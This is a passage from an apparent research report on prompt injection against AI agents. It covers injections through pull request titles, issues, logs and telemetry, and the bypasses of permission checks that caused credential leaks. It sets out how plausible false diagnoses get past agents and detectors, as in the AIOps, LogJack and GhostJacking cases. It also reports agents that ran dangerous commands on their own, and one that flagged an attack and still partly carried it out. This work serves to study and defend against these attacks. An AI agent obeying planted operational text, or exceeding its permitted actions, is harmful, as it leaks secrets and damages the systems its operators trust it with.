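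| Agent | Field | Access the attacker needed | Outcome in the test | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Ability to open a pull request that the workflow runs on with its secrets | Agent posted an API key and a GitHub token in a comment | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation, paid $100 |
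| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Ability to open an issue and comment on it | Agent posted its API key in a public comment | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue's description | Ability to open an issue, plus a project member who assigns it to Copilot | Agent put four credentials in a file in a pull request | Called it a known limitation, said it was exploring further restrictions, paid $500 |

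The first row is the clearest published evidence that a single line is enough for a prompt injection. Claude Code Security Review copied the pull request's title into its prompt unaltered and placed no limits on the agent's tools. Anthropic said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That warning is fair, but the limitation is odd for a tool meant to review other people's code.

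Guan was unimpressed by the fix because blocking one command leaves other commands that can reach the same data. Guan would prefer a short list of permitted tools.

GitHub had protected Copilot more thoroughly. It removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned its changes for credentials and restricted its network connections, but Guan got past all three protections. The planted text was in an HTML comment, which GitHub's normal view of an issue doesn't display, so the person who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request. A filter that strips hidden text would have removed the comment, but it wouldn't remove instructions from a visible pull request title. GitHub closed the report as a known issue it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it after Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code.

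These were demonstrations, and Guan names no victims.

### Who may start Claude Code Action

By default, Claude Code Action runs only for people who have write access to the repository. If this check works, an outsider's issue never reaches the model. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found a way around the check in January 2026.

The check accepted every GitHub App, a type of account that software uses, on the assumption that administrators had installed it. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in any public repository, even if nobody has installed it there. The action's mode for running automated tasks lacked the second check for human users that its other mode had.

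An attacker could therefore open an issue through an app and put instructions in its description. RyotaK showed that Claude would then read credentials from the runner and write them back into the issue. The attacker could use these credentials to obtain a token with write access to the repository's code. Anthropic used a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and, through it, the projects that depended on it. Anthropic received the report on 12 January and closed the bypass on 16 January by requiring a human user in both modes.

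RyotaK next reported that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, switched off the write-access check, so an attacker didn't need to bypass it. An outsider's issue could lead the agent to reveal a GitHub token in a public summary of the run. Anyone with the token could edit issues, including one that a trusted user had just written to start a more powerful workflow. If the attacker edited that issue before Claude fetched it, Claude would treat the new text as the trusted user's.

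Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, removed secrets from the processes that Claude starts, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after they trigger it. A change recorded in *Claude Code Action* also makes the prompt use the title as it was at the time of the trigger, rather than one fetched later. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total. The fixes were complete in version 1.0.94, and The Hacker News advises users to update to at least that version and then audit any workflow that people without write access can start.

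CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could bypass the cutoff for late edits. The collaborator could wait for a maintainer to start a run, then move the cutoff forward so that newly written text counted as earlier text. The maintainer's run, which could edit and push code, would then read that text. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.5.

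This kind of permission check covers only the account that starts a run. The agent can still read text from people who were never checked, and many people may have written on a public issue.

Microsoft found a different weakness in the same product. Anthropic had isolated the shell that Claude uses on a runner and removed secrets from it, but the tool for reading files ran outside that isolation. In a test workflow that any user could start, planted text led Claude to read and reveal the Anthropic API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128.

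Microsoft began this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. In a copy of a large documentation project, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to open a pull request that added malicious code to a page. Visitors would have been at risk only if the change had gone live. Microsoft thinks the issue's author was testing attacks before using or disclosing them. So people outside the research teams were already experimenting with the method, though Microsoft reports no damage from these attempts.

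### Do GitHub's defaults already prevent this?

Several of these attacks work only if a project has weakened its own settings. By default, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, the copies in which outside contributors make their changes. An agent in such a workflow has no secrets to leak, and it often can't run at all because the key it needs to call its model is one of those secrets.

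The *GitInject* experiments partly support the sceptic. Isbarov and colleagues used the vendors' published configurations, except that they had to change the trigger of Google's workflow to `pull_request_target`, which gives pull requests from forks access to secrets.

Guan acknowledges that the riskier setting isn't the default but says that some real repositories use it. This is true, though neither Guan nor any other source cited here counts them. The code search found tens of thousands of workflow files, but that doesn't show how many projects are exposed because the search didn't separate them from safe ones.

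The rule about forks doesn't apply to issues. The Cline and Gemini CLI workflows both ran on new issues and had access to secrets. Claude Code Action's write-access check applies to issues, but a maintainer who wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports has to switch it off, as Anthropic's own example did.

The defaults therefore protect a project that keeps them and uses an agent only to review pull requests, but they do much less for one that uses an agent to answer the public. Some projects also require a maintainer to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues left this out of their tests, noting that a refusal blocks the attack but an approval leaves the project just as exposed. A maintainer who approves a run may not have read every field the agent will read.

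### How strong is the evidence for commit messages?

There is good evidence that prompt injection can work through titles and issue descriptions. Guan demonstrated an attack through a pull request title, Khan through an issue title, and Daelman and RyotaK through issue descriptions. Many of the warnings about these fields also mention commit messages, but hardly any of the tests used them.

In PromptPwnd, Daelman lists commit messages among the text that vulnerable workflows put into prompts, and uses one to explain how an injection might work. CyberScoop repeated this in its coverage. However, the attack that Daelman carried out used an issue. Microsoft advises developers to tell their agents that commit messages are untrusted data, but does not report an attack through one.

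The one direct test is reported in Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025. The researchers planted instructions in commit messages, issues, source code, and the descriptions and comments of merge requests, GitLab's term for pull requests. Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, which ran on Claude, responded to the instructions in every location.

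This is evidence that injection through commit messages can work, but it is limited because Legit Security doesn't say how many times it tried, what the commit message made Duo do, or whether Duo ever ignored one. Its full attack instead planted text in the source code of a public merge request. When a user asked Duo about the code, Duo fetched changes from a private project the user had access to and sent them out in an image URL, much as Gordon did in Docker Desktop. The attacker only needed to contribute to a public project that the victim would ask about. Legit Security reported the problem in February 2025, and GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites. GitLab said it had also fixed the prompt injection, but Legit Security describes only the display change.

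The result is also old. Isbarov and colleagues write that leading models have grown more resistant to instructions in pull request and issue text. They found a more serious problem in configuration files such as `CLAUDE.md`. An agent loads these files as guidance from the project's owner, even when they arrive in the pull request it is reviewing. Every vendor's agent they tested was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. An attacker who can open a pull request can include such a file, and would have little reason to use a commit message instead.

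It would still be a mistake to treat commit messages as safe, because GitHub fills in the title of a single-commit pull request from the commit message, and the title is the field that Guan used. But nobody has shown how often current agents follow instructions in commit messages, and no known incident has involved a commit message.

A commit's author field can also mislead an agent, even when it contains no instruction. Git lets the author of a commit enter any name and email address, and *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows a commit under the name of a well-known chief executive who didn't write it. SC Media reports a test by Manifold Security in which a Claude-based reviewer approved malicious code because the commit appeared to come from a trusted developer. Manifold had told the reviewer to approve work from "recognized industry legends", which few real projects would do. A detector that looks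 for planted instructions would miss such a commit, because the field contains only a name. The workflow would have to verify the author's identity another way, such as with Git's cryptographic signatures.

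## Log and trace fields that outsiders can fill

Anyone who can reach a website can add text to its logs, without the account needed to write a GitHub issue title. Companies have good reasons to keep log text, and operations agents read it when something goes wrong. In the most detailed experiments so far, agents rejected or ignored explicit commands in their telemetry but usually accepted false explanations.

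### Why systems record what strangers send

A web server typically adds a line to its access log for every request. Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server, describes a common format that produces lines like this one:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [05/Dec/2026:14:02:11 +0000] "GET /summer-sale HTTP/1.1" 404 196 "https://example.org/deals" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64)"
```

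The server supplies the visitor's network address, the time, the status code (404 means the page doesn't exist) and the size of the reply. The visitor's software supplies the three parts in quotation marks: the request, the page that linked to it, and the browser's description of itself, called the User-Agent. If the page required a login, a user name would replace the second hyphen. Apache advises against trusting that name when the status code is 401, because the visitor hasn't yet proved who they are.

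Operators need these fields to tell one problem from another. Hundreds of 404 errors could come from an outdated link on a popular site or from someone probing for weaknesses, and the requested addresses usually show which. The usernames in a series of failed logins can show whether one customer forgot a password or an attacker is working through a list of accounts.

Following security guidance also leads teams to store a lot of text from outsiders. *A09:2021* (2021), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, recommends logging failed logins, refused access and rejected input. OWASP's *CRV2 LoggingCode* lists the User-Agent among the details worth keeping. In Britain, the Department for Education's *Logging application errors and information* calls for records of application errors, validation failures and failed logins.

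Applications are more likely to log a visitor's input when a request fails. A fixed message and an internal identifier are often enough to record a success, but the value that caused a failure may be the most useful clue, so developers put it in the error message. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection through cloud logs, describes this as typical application behaviour. Apache lets operators log the User-Agent only for requests that end in certain errors.

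When an application logs that a user doesn't exist, it may copy the whole submitted name into the message. Unlike a registered name, which has already passed the site's rules on length and characters, this name may not have been checked at all.

Applications differ greatly in how much they record. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports measurements from three test applications. For every 100 requests, a social network produced about 75 records containing the researchers' text, a hotel booking site produced 22 and an online shop produced fewer than six.

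Traces, which follow a request from one service to the next, have similar fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* requires the status code to be an integer but defines the full web address and the User-Agent as strings. By default, the name of each step in a trace must not contain the requested path. This rule is meant to keep the number of different names small, but it also keeps some outside text out of them.

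OWASP tells developers to clean line breaks and separators out of logged input because an attacker could use them to forge a log entry. This protects the programs that parse logs, but it doesn't stop an agent from following an instruction written as an ordinary sentence.

A firewall usually records the requests it blocks, so their text still ends up in the logs. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, researchers at the security company Tenet demonstrated attacks they called GhostJacking. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, text from correctly blocked requests stayed in security logs and later misled agents that investigated them. The demonstrations involved products from Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, and all took place in a laboratory.

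An agent's own logs can also contain text from outsiders. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' machines, copied some text from outside connections word for word into logs it might later read to debug itself. In Eye Security's test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and raised an alert. The developers still changed the logging, and PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* reports that versions from 2026.2.13 onward clean or shorten the logged values. This is a sensible precaution because it doesn't depend on the model detecting injected text.

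### Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist is an AI assistant that helps Google Cloud customers manage their systems and can summarise log entries. Researchers at the security company Tenable noticed that it read the raw entries to do this, and they tested whether a stranger's text in an entry could change the summary.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a test in which researchers put instructions in the User-Agent field of a request to a small program that stood in for a victim's service. Google's logging system stored the request. When a user clicked the "Explain this log entry" button, Cloud Assist's summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page.

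The attack was hard to notice because the interface hid the full log entry unless the user opened a section called "Additional prompt details". Most users would have seen only a summary from Google's own assistant. Cloud Assist could also fetch the malicious entry in response to a general question about recent activity, without the user selecting it.

Tenable also suggested a more serious attack, in which the assistant would look up a customer's cloud resources or permission errors and put the findings into a link. It wrote that this "should be possible" because Cloud Assist had the necessary access, but did not report carrying it out. The attack it demonstrated produced a misleading summary with a phishing link, and its advisory rated the risk as medium.

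According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the company reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025. Google began releasing a fix in late February and said on 5 March, eleven weeks after the report, that the problem was solved. Tenable published the advisory on 19 March and the longer account on 30 September.

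To fix this, Google stopped turning web addresses in log summaries into clickable links. A user still sees the address but has to copy it to visit the page. As with Docker's later block on images in Gordon's replies, the model still read the planted text, so Cloud Assist could still have repeated a false statement about the log entry.

Tenable warns that other sources an attacker can write to, including the metadata of cloud resources, could cause the same problem. That would cover the tags and labels described earlier, although Tenable demonstrated the attack only through a log.

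### 180 attacks on operations agents

Cloud Assist was only summarising a log, but Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that had to find the cause of an incident and submit a remedy. These agents could read logs, metrics and traces, and run shell commands. The researchers planted false explanations in the telemetry, each recommending a harmful remedy, and counted how often the agents adopted those remedies.

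The experiments used three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash adds supervision of the agent's workflow and lessons from past failures.

The three harmful remedies were to add an untrusted source of software, to downgrade a service to a version with known flaws, and to weaken a security setting. The researchers ran every combination five times, resetting the application before each run:

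$$3 \text{ applications} \times 2 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ models} \times 3 \text{ remedies} \times 5 \text{ runs} = 180 \text{ trials}$$

The agents chose the harmful remedy in about 90% of the trials.

| What varied | Option | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
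| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Untrusted software source | 88% |
| | Weaker security setting | 88% |
| | Downgrade to a vulnerable version | 93% |

The attack had its lowest success rate, 82% of trials, on the hotel booking site, where outsiders could write to only one field, the web address recorded in traces. Web addresses encode spaces and many other characters, so the planted text reached the agent distorted, and the agent sometimes ignored it. A restrictive format can evidently make a message harder to read without making it safe, which is also a reason to be wary of Kubernetes labels and branch names.

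The choice of model mattered more than the agent design. GPT-4.1 was better at detecting text planted in the log. Even so, Flash running on GPT-4.1, the stronger agent on the stronger model, chose the harmful remedy in 82.2% of its trials.

The researchers also examined why some attacks failed. Their chart shows 20 failures, although the success rates imply 18, so its counts are approximate. In nine of the 20, the planted text never reached the agent. The agent ignored the text or gave it little weight in seven, and recognised an attack in only four. On these counts, an agent that read the false explanation recommended the harmful remedy about 94% of the time.

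Some agents made the false explanation more convincing. In one run on the social network, the planted text blamed a series of errors on the web server's version. The agent looked up the exact version and added it to its report. This detail was true and wasn't public, so an engineer might reasonably have taken it as a sign that the agent had investigated properly. But the agent had confirmed only which version was running, not that it caused the errors, though it could have used the shell to investigate the cause.

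### What the 90% measures

A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted the remedy the attacker wanted. In a company that lets its agent make changes without approval, submitting it could directly compromise a system. Elsewhere, an engineer would still have to accept the recommendation. Pasquini and colleagues chose remedies that would look ordinary to an engineer but did not test whether real engineers would approve them.

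Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether each agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a judge that was wrong one time in ten would still pass such a check about 12% of the time. However, the judge only had to compare two remedies, which is a fairly easy task. Occasional errors could shift the 90% figure by a few points, but not enough to make a rare failure look common.

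The applications also had no broken component for the agents to find, because their web errors came from the researchers' own requests. In a real outage, an agent could weigh the false explanation against evidence of the true cause, and might choose correctly more often. Still, the agents in these trials could have found the true explanation, which was that someone was sending the application bad requests. Agents working on the same social network application often did find it when the planted text was a crude command.

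The 90% is not a reliable estimate for current agents, mainly because the models tested are now old. The first version of the paper appeared in August 2025, and its experiments used a GPT-4o release from August 2024 and a GPT-4.1 release from April 2025. The drop from 96% to 84% between them suggests that better models resist the attack more often, but two models are too few to predict how a current one would do.

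The result doesn't seem to depend on an alert. In a smaller test, Flash and GPT-4.1 inspected each application without being told that anything was wrong, and the agent chose the harmful remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

### Planted commands and planted false diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injection phrasings from public sources, each telling the agent to carry out the harmful remedy. They tried every phrasing three times on the social network, with ReAct and GPT-4o, which their earlier results suggested was the easiest target. They also switched off GPT-4o's external safeguards so these wouldn't block the text first.

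None of the commands worked. The agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures in 53.6% of the runs. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in 3.6% it ran out of steps. These percentages fit 28 runs better than the planned 30, but two missing runs would barely change the contrast with false explanations, which succeeded 97% of the time on the same application.

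The agents rejected an explicit command but accepted a false, plausible diagnosis that led to the same harmful action. Developers train models to resist commands in tool results that try to replace the agent's task. A planted diagnosis leaves the task in place and offers the agent what it is supposed to find, a cause and a remedy.

Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking usually means an AI system finds a shortcut to a good score without doing what its designers wanted. Here, the attacker supplies the shortcut, an easy answer that lets the agent finish its investigation. The plainer name "false diagnosis" makes the problem easier to recognise for anyone who has followed a bad lead during an outage.

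Error messages often suggest repairs. Apache's manual says its error log will often contain "details of what went wrong and how to fix it". An agent that ignored all such advice would be worse at its job, so it needs to know which part of an entry the server wrote and which part came from a visitor. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their planted entries had no legitimate reason to contain repair instructions. In their example this is clearly right, because the advice appeared where a user name should have been.

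This also makes false diagnoses hard to filter. A detector trained to find instructions may not flag a statement about a web server, and two of the three detectors tested in the same paper missed every false diagnosis. The paper's own defence, AIOpsShield, instead replaces outsiders' text before the agent reads it.

Part of the difference between commands and diagnoses may come from relevance. The researchers fitted the false diagnoses to each application, while many of the standard command phrasings were written for chatbots and were unrelated to servers. A command that suited the incident might have done better than zero, though the experiment can't show by how much.

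Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found a similar pattern with less tailored text. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, sort synthetic security log entries into harmless and malicious. With no defences, open commands never made it label a malicious entry harmless, but false claims that a security administrator had approved the entry did so in 68% of cases.

The model did worse when it wrote summaries, which was also Cloud Assist's task. Text that imitated the system's own verdict led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. It almost never called the entry harmless outright, so a check for the word "harmless" would have missed the problem. Open commands also succeeded in 7% of cases. The model had no tools in these tests, so the harm was limited to what a human analyst might overlook.

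Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from the results of earlier research. It predicted that open commands would fool the undefended classifier in 92% of cases, but the real figure was zero. A company that tests its agent only with well-known injection phrases could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the agent is safe, because models have learned to recognise those phrases.

A false diagnosis can seem more trustworthy after one agent passes it to another. In one GhostJacking demonstration, an attacker's text reached Seer, the agent that analyses errors for the monitoring service Sentry. SC Media reports that Seer included the attacker's proposed solution in its own analysis. Cursor, a coding agent that had asked Sentry about the error, trusted the analysis and ran a malicious package. The advice appeared to be Sentry's own, with no sign that an outsider had written it.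 Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar loss of information about sources when agents merge their memories.

### Straiker's Kubernetes demonstration

In August 2026, Straiker, a company that sells security products for AI agents, published *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026). It describes an agent that monitored a fictional coffee shop's website on Kubernetes and could make changes without approval. The planted text arrived as the user name in a failed login. It looked like a health alert from the monitoring system and came with a manifest that would supposedly fix the problem.

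The agent applied the manifest, which started a container with extensive access to its host machine. The researchers used that access to encrypt the shop's files and replace its website with a ransom demand. The agent then tried to repair the outage it had caused, but the attack blocked its repairs for 20 minutes, until the researchers' software stopped as planned.

The injected instructions reached the agent through telemetry, not Kubernetes annotations. But the manifest's labels and annotations made the harmful change look routine by describing the new container as part of the monitoring system. Arrucha doesn't report a run without them, so it is unclear whether they affected the agent's decision.

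The demonstration is weak evidence about how easily an agent can be fooled. Straiker built the agent, the shop and the attack, and reports no success rate. According to Arrucha, the agent's standing prompt already described a failed login alongside a faulty health record and included an instruction to apply the remedy. The planted text matched that description, so the agent was following its operator's instructions quite closely.

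It is better evidence of what can happen after an agent is fooled. Arrucha blames the agent's configuration rather than Amazon's AI service or the model, because the agent could create privileged containers without a Kubernetes policy check or human approval. An agent without those permissions could have made the same false diagnosis from the planted user name, but it couldn't have started the container.

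## How models and detectors respond to instructions in operational records

Pasquini and colleagues tested only two models, both from OpenAI. In April 2026, *LogJack* compared eight models from seven companies on one set of planted texts. One model never ran a planted command, while another did so in 86% of trials. None of the three detectors that scanned the texts caught more than one of them.

### How LogJack works

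Harsh Shah wrote the benchmark's 42 records and stored them as real resources in Amazon's cloud. They include application logs, error reports, build output and audit entries. In 32 of them, planted text recommends a harmful command. Most of these commands would take actions such as granting extra permissions, copying data out or changing a setting, and six would run an attacker's code. The other ten records are harmless controls. Some describe an incident that an engineer has already fixed and the steps taken, to test whether a model repeats old repairs.

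The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The harness intercepted every command, so none ran, and the benchmark counted a command as run if the model requested it. A trial lasted up to eight turns but ended at the first dangerous request.

Harsh Shah gave each model three system prompts. Under one, the model was allowed to investigate and fix problems; under another, it was told to write a report and forbidden to make fixes; and under the last, it had to carry out any fix it found. Shah ran every record five times with each combination of model and prompt, for 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per combination.

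The strictest measure counts a trial only if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. A broader measure counts any dangerous command, including those the model came up with itself. The benchmark also records whether the model flagged the text as a possible attack. These are the results when the prompt allowed fixes:

| Model | Ran the planted command | 95% confidence interval | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the text |
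|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 79.9–91.2% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 45.7–61.7% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 44.5–60.4% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 25.9–41.0% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10.4–22.2% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 7.3–17.9% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 4.9–14.2% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 |
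| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0–2.3% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 |

The three models that ran the planted command in more than half of their trials are the oldest of the eight. This fits the improvement that Pasquini and colleagues saw between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Age doesn't explain everything, though, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same month, and only Opus, the larger model, ran any planted commands.

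The confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the 160 trials as independent. There were only 32 texts, each tried five times, and a model that obeys a text once will often obey it again. GPT-4o resisted one openly commanding text in all five trials and obeyed another, which resembled routine repair advice, in all five. If all five trials of a text always gave the same result, Sonnet's zero failures would amount to only 32 independent observations, and the upper end of its interval would be about 11% instead of 2.3%. Opus's 14 failures could come from as few as three texts.

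### Forbidding or ordering fixes

Models ran the planted command far less often when they were asked for a report and forbidden to make fixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 53.8% of trials to 1.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 52.5% to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Next each ran the command once in 160 trials, and three other models never did. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which still ran it in 30.0% of trials.

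An operator who only wants a diagnosis can quickly add an instruction that asks the agent for a report. Part of the improvement, though, comes from how *LogJack* scores responses. It counts an agent as safe if the agent recommends the harmful command to an engineer instead of running it, while Pasquini and colleagues would have scored that recommendation as a successful attack. The instruction also works only if the model obeys it, unlike a restriction on the agent's tools.

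Harsh Shah published results with all three prompts for the six texts that would run an attacker's code. Each figure is out of 30 trials:

| Model | Fixes allowed | Fixes forbidden | Fixes ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
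| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the vulnerable models did somewhat worse when the prompt ordered them to carry out fixes. Llama improved, falling from 29 to 19, for no obvious reason. With only six texts, a difference of one or two trials is not meaningful, but the two Claude models were at least consistent, with zero under every prompt.

### Noticing an injection and resisting it

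Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials. Harsh Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that Sonnet generated under the influence of the planted text. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in its 50 control trials on harmless records, which supports this explanation.

Harsh Shah concludes that noticing an injection and resisting it are distinct abilities, and that a high detection rate doesn't prevent dangerous commands. This is plausible, but the published totals don't quite prove it. Sonnet ran dangerous commands in 31 trials and left 45 trials unflagged, so it could have flagged none of the dangerous ones. The same is true of Opus, which ran dangerous commands in 25 trials and left 32 unflagged. Settling the question would require the number of trials that had both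 a flag and a dangerous command.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the outside address it contained, but then ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting. An engineer who saw only that Gemini had detected the attack would have been wrongly reassured.

The strict measure excludes this case because the edited command no longer matched the planted one. Such edits may help explain why Gemini ran some dangerous command in 88.1% of trials but the exact planted one in only 53.8%. Gemini ran a dangerous command in only one of 50 control trials, so the planted texts probably caused most of that difference.

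The rule for ending trials could also make a model look safer than it is. A trial stopped as soon as the model ran a dangerous command, even one of its own, so Sonnet's 0% covers only the first dangerous command in each trial. It might have run the planted command next. Harsh Shah had a good reason for the rule, since the harness's reply to an intercepted command would have influenced what the model did afterwards.

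If the harness pauses the agent as soon as the model flags a suspicious record, a person can step in before the next tool call. But the model may already have followed the record's instructions if it only mentions its suspicion in a final report.

### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 control trials, although nobody had planted anything in those records. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nine, Devstral in two, and GPT-4o and Gemini in one each. The other three models never did. When the prompt forbade fixes, none of the eight models ran a dangerous command in a control trial.

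Opus ran dangerous commands in 25 attack trials (15.6%), a slightly lower rate than the 18% on harmless records. Only the 14 trials in which it ran the planted command itself clearly show an effect of the attack. The other 11 may just be what Opus does when it has permission to fix things, though without the controls a tester would have blamed the planted text for those too.

Models seem to differ in whether they read operational text as instructions or as information. Devstral treated one planted text as an authority. It explained that the logs documented the resolution, then ran the recommended permission change in all five trials. An agent that treats records this way could cause harm even without an attacker. It might find last month's workaround in an incident report and apply it again to a system where it now does damage. The same could happen with an annotation or a commit message,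 since people record old fixes there too.

### How far to trust the percentages

One person wrote all of *LogJack*'s texts by hand, drawing on experience with cloud operations, and rated their difficulty without an outside check. Another author's texts would give different rates and might well reorder the models in the middle of the table. The planted commands pointed only to example.com, a domain reserved for documentation, which may have led some models to suspect a test.

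Commands counted as dangerous if they matched a list of search patterns, which nobody validated. Harsh Shah calls this method brittle. The brittleness matters less for the strict measure, since comparing a command with a known text is simple. It matters more for the 31 dangerous commands that Sonnet came up with and for the control results, where a harmless command could easily match a pattern and be counted as dangerous.

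The agent could request any command, whereas many companies limit their agents to a few. Harsh Shah therefore treats the results as an upper limit on the damage. Shah also didn't test any commercial debugging agent. The gap between Llama and the Claude models is much too large for these limitations to explain, but a gap of a few points, such as the one between Devstral and Kimi, isn't reliable.

### Detectors that miss text in logs

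Some companies put a detector between the agent's tools and the model to flag injections before the model reads them. *LogJack* passed its records through several such products without letting them block anything, so it could measure detectors and models separately. Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on the false diagnoses that had fooled operations agents in about 90% of trials.

| Detector | Tested by | Planted texts missed | False alarms on harmless text |
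|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | *LogJack* | 31 of 32 | None reported |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | *LogJack* | 32 of 32 | None reported |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | *LogJack* | 31 of 32 | One control |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Pasquini and colleagues | 100% | None |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Pasquini and colleagues | 100% | None |
| DataSentinel | Pasquini and colleagues | 85% | None |

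Harsh Shah also tried Amazon's detector, but it doesn't inspect tool results, so it never scanned the records. An operator could switch it on and reasonably believe that it covers logs.

None of the three detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tested raised a false alarm, but two of them avoided false alarms only because they flagged nothing. The third, DataSentinel, which its developers trained against an adaptive adversary, recognised 15% of the planted entries. That rate is far too low for a filter, although it might alert someone if an attacker planted many copies.

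*LogJack* reports that the detectors caught the same texts when they appeared without log formatting. None of the text was hidden or encoded. Harsh Shah attributes the difference to developers training these classifiers on blunt attempts to override a model's instructions, and to timestamps, severity levels and service names making a passage look like routine machine output. He calls this "contextual camouflage". The paper gives no counts for the texts in isolation, so it is unclear what share of them the detectors caught.

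The detectors probably miss false diagnoses because a false diagnosis doesn't try to take over the agent's task, which is what these classifiers look for. Surrounding context can't fully explain the misses, because Pasquini and colleagues had each detector examine one line at a time and the false diagnoses still got through. The formatting within each line of telemetry is a less likely explanation.

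A harness that has already split a record into fields could modestly improve detection by sending each free-text value to the detector separately. Harsh Shah's evidence suggests that this should catch more planted commands, but it would probably do little against false diagnoses. Neither paper tested this on image labels, annotations or commit messages. It could also cause more false alarms, since annotations can legitimately contain instructions.

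Harsh Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google and also filed a report with Microsoft. Google replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety guardrails. Both companies may have improved their detectors since these tests, but Microsoft's product missed nearly everything when Pasquini and colleagues used it, and again when *LogJack* used it some months later.

### What developers report about newer models

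AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, taken from public competitions and chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts.

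With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer's graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the setting closest to an agent that reads infrastructure records. Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time overall against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The conditions weren't identical, because some of the company's other safety classifiers sent about half of the coding runs to an older Claude model. That seems to have made little difference, since attacks succeeded about equally often on both models.

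Fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security", as Anthropic warns in the same card. It therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. Shade then had 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios:

| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with Anthropic's probes | Scenarios with the probes |
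|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
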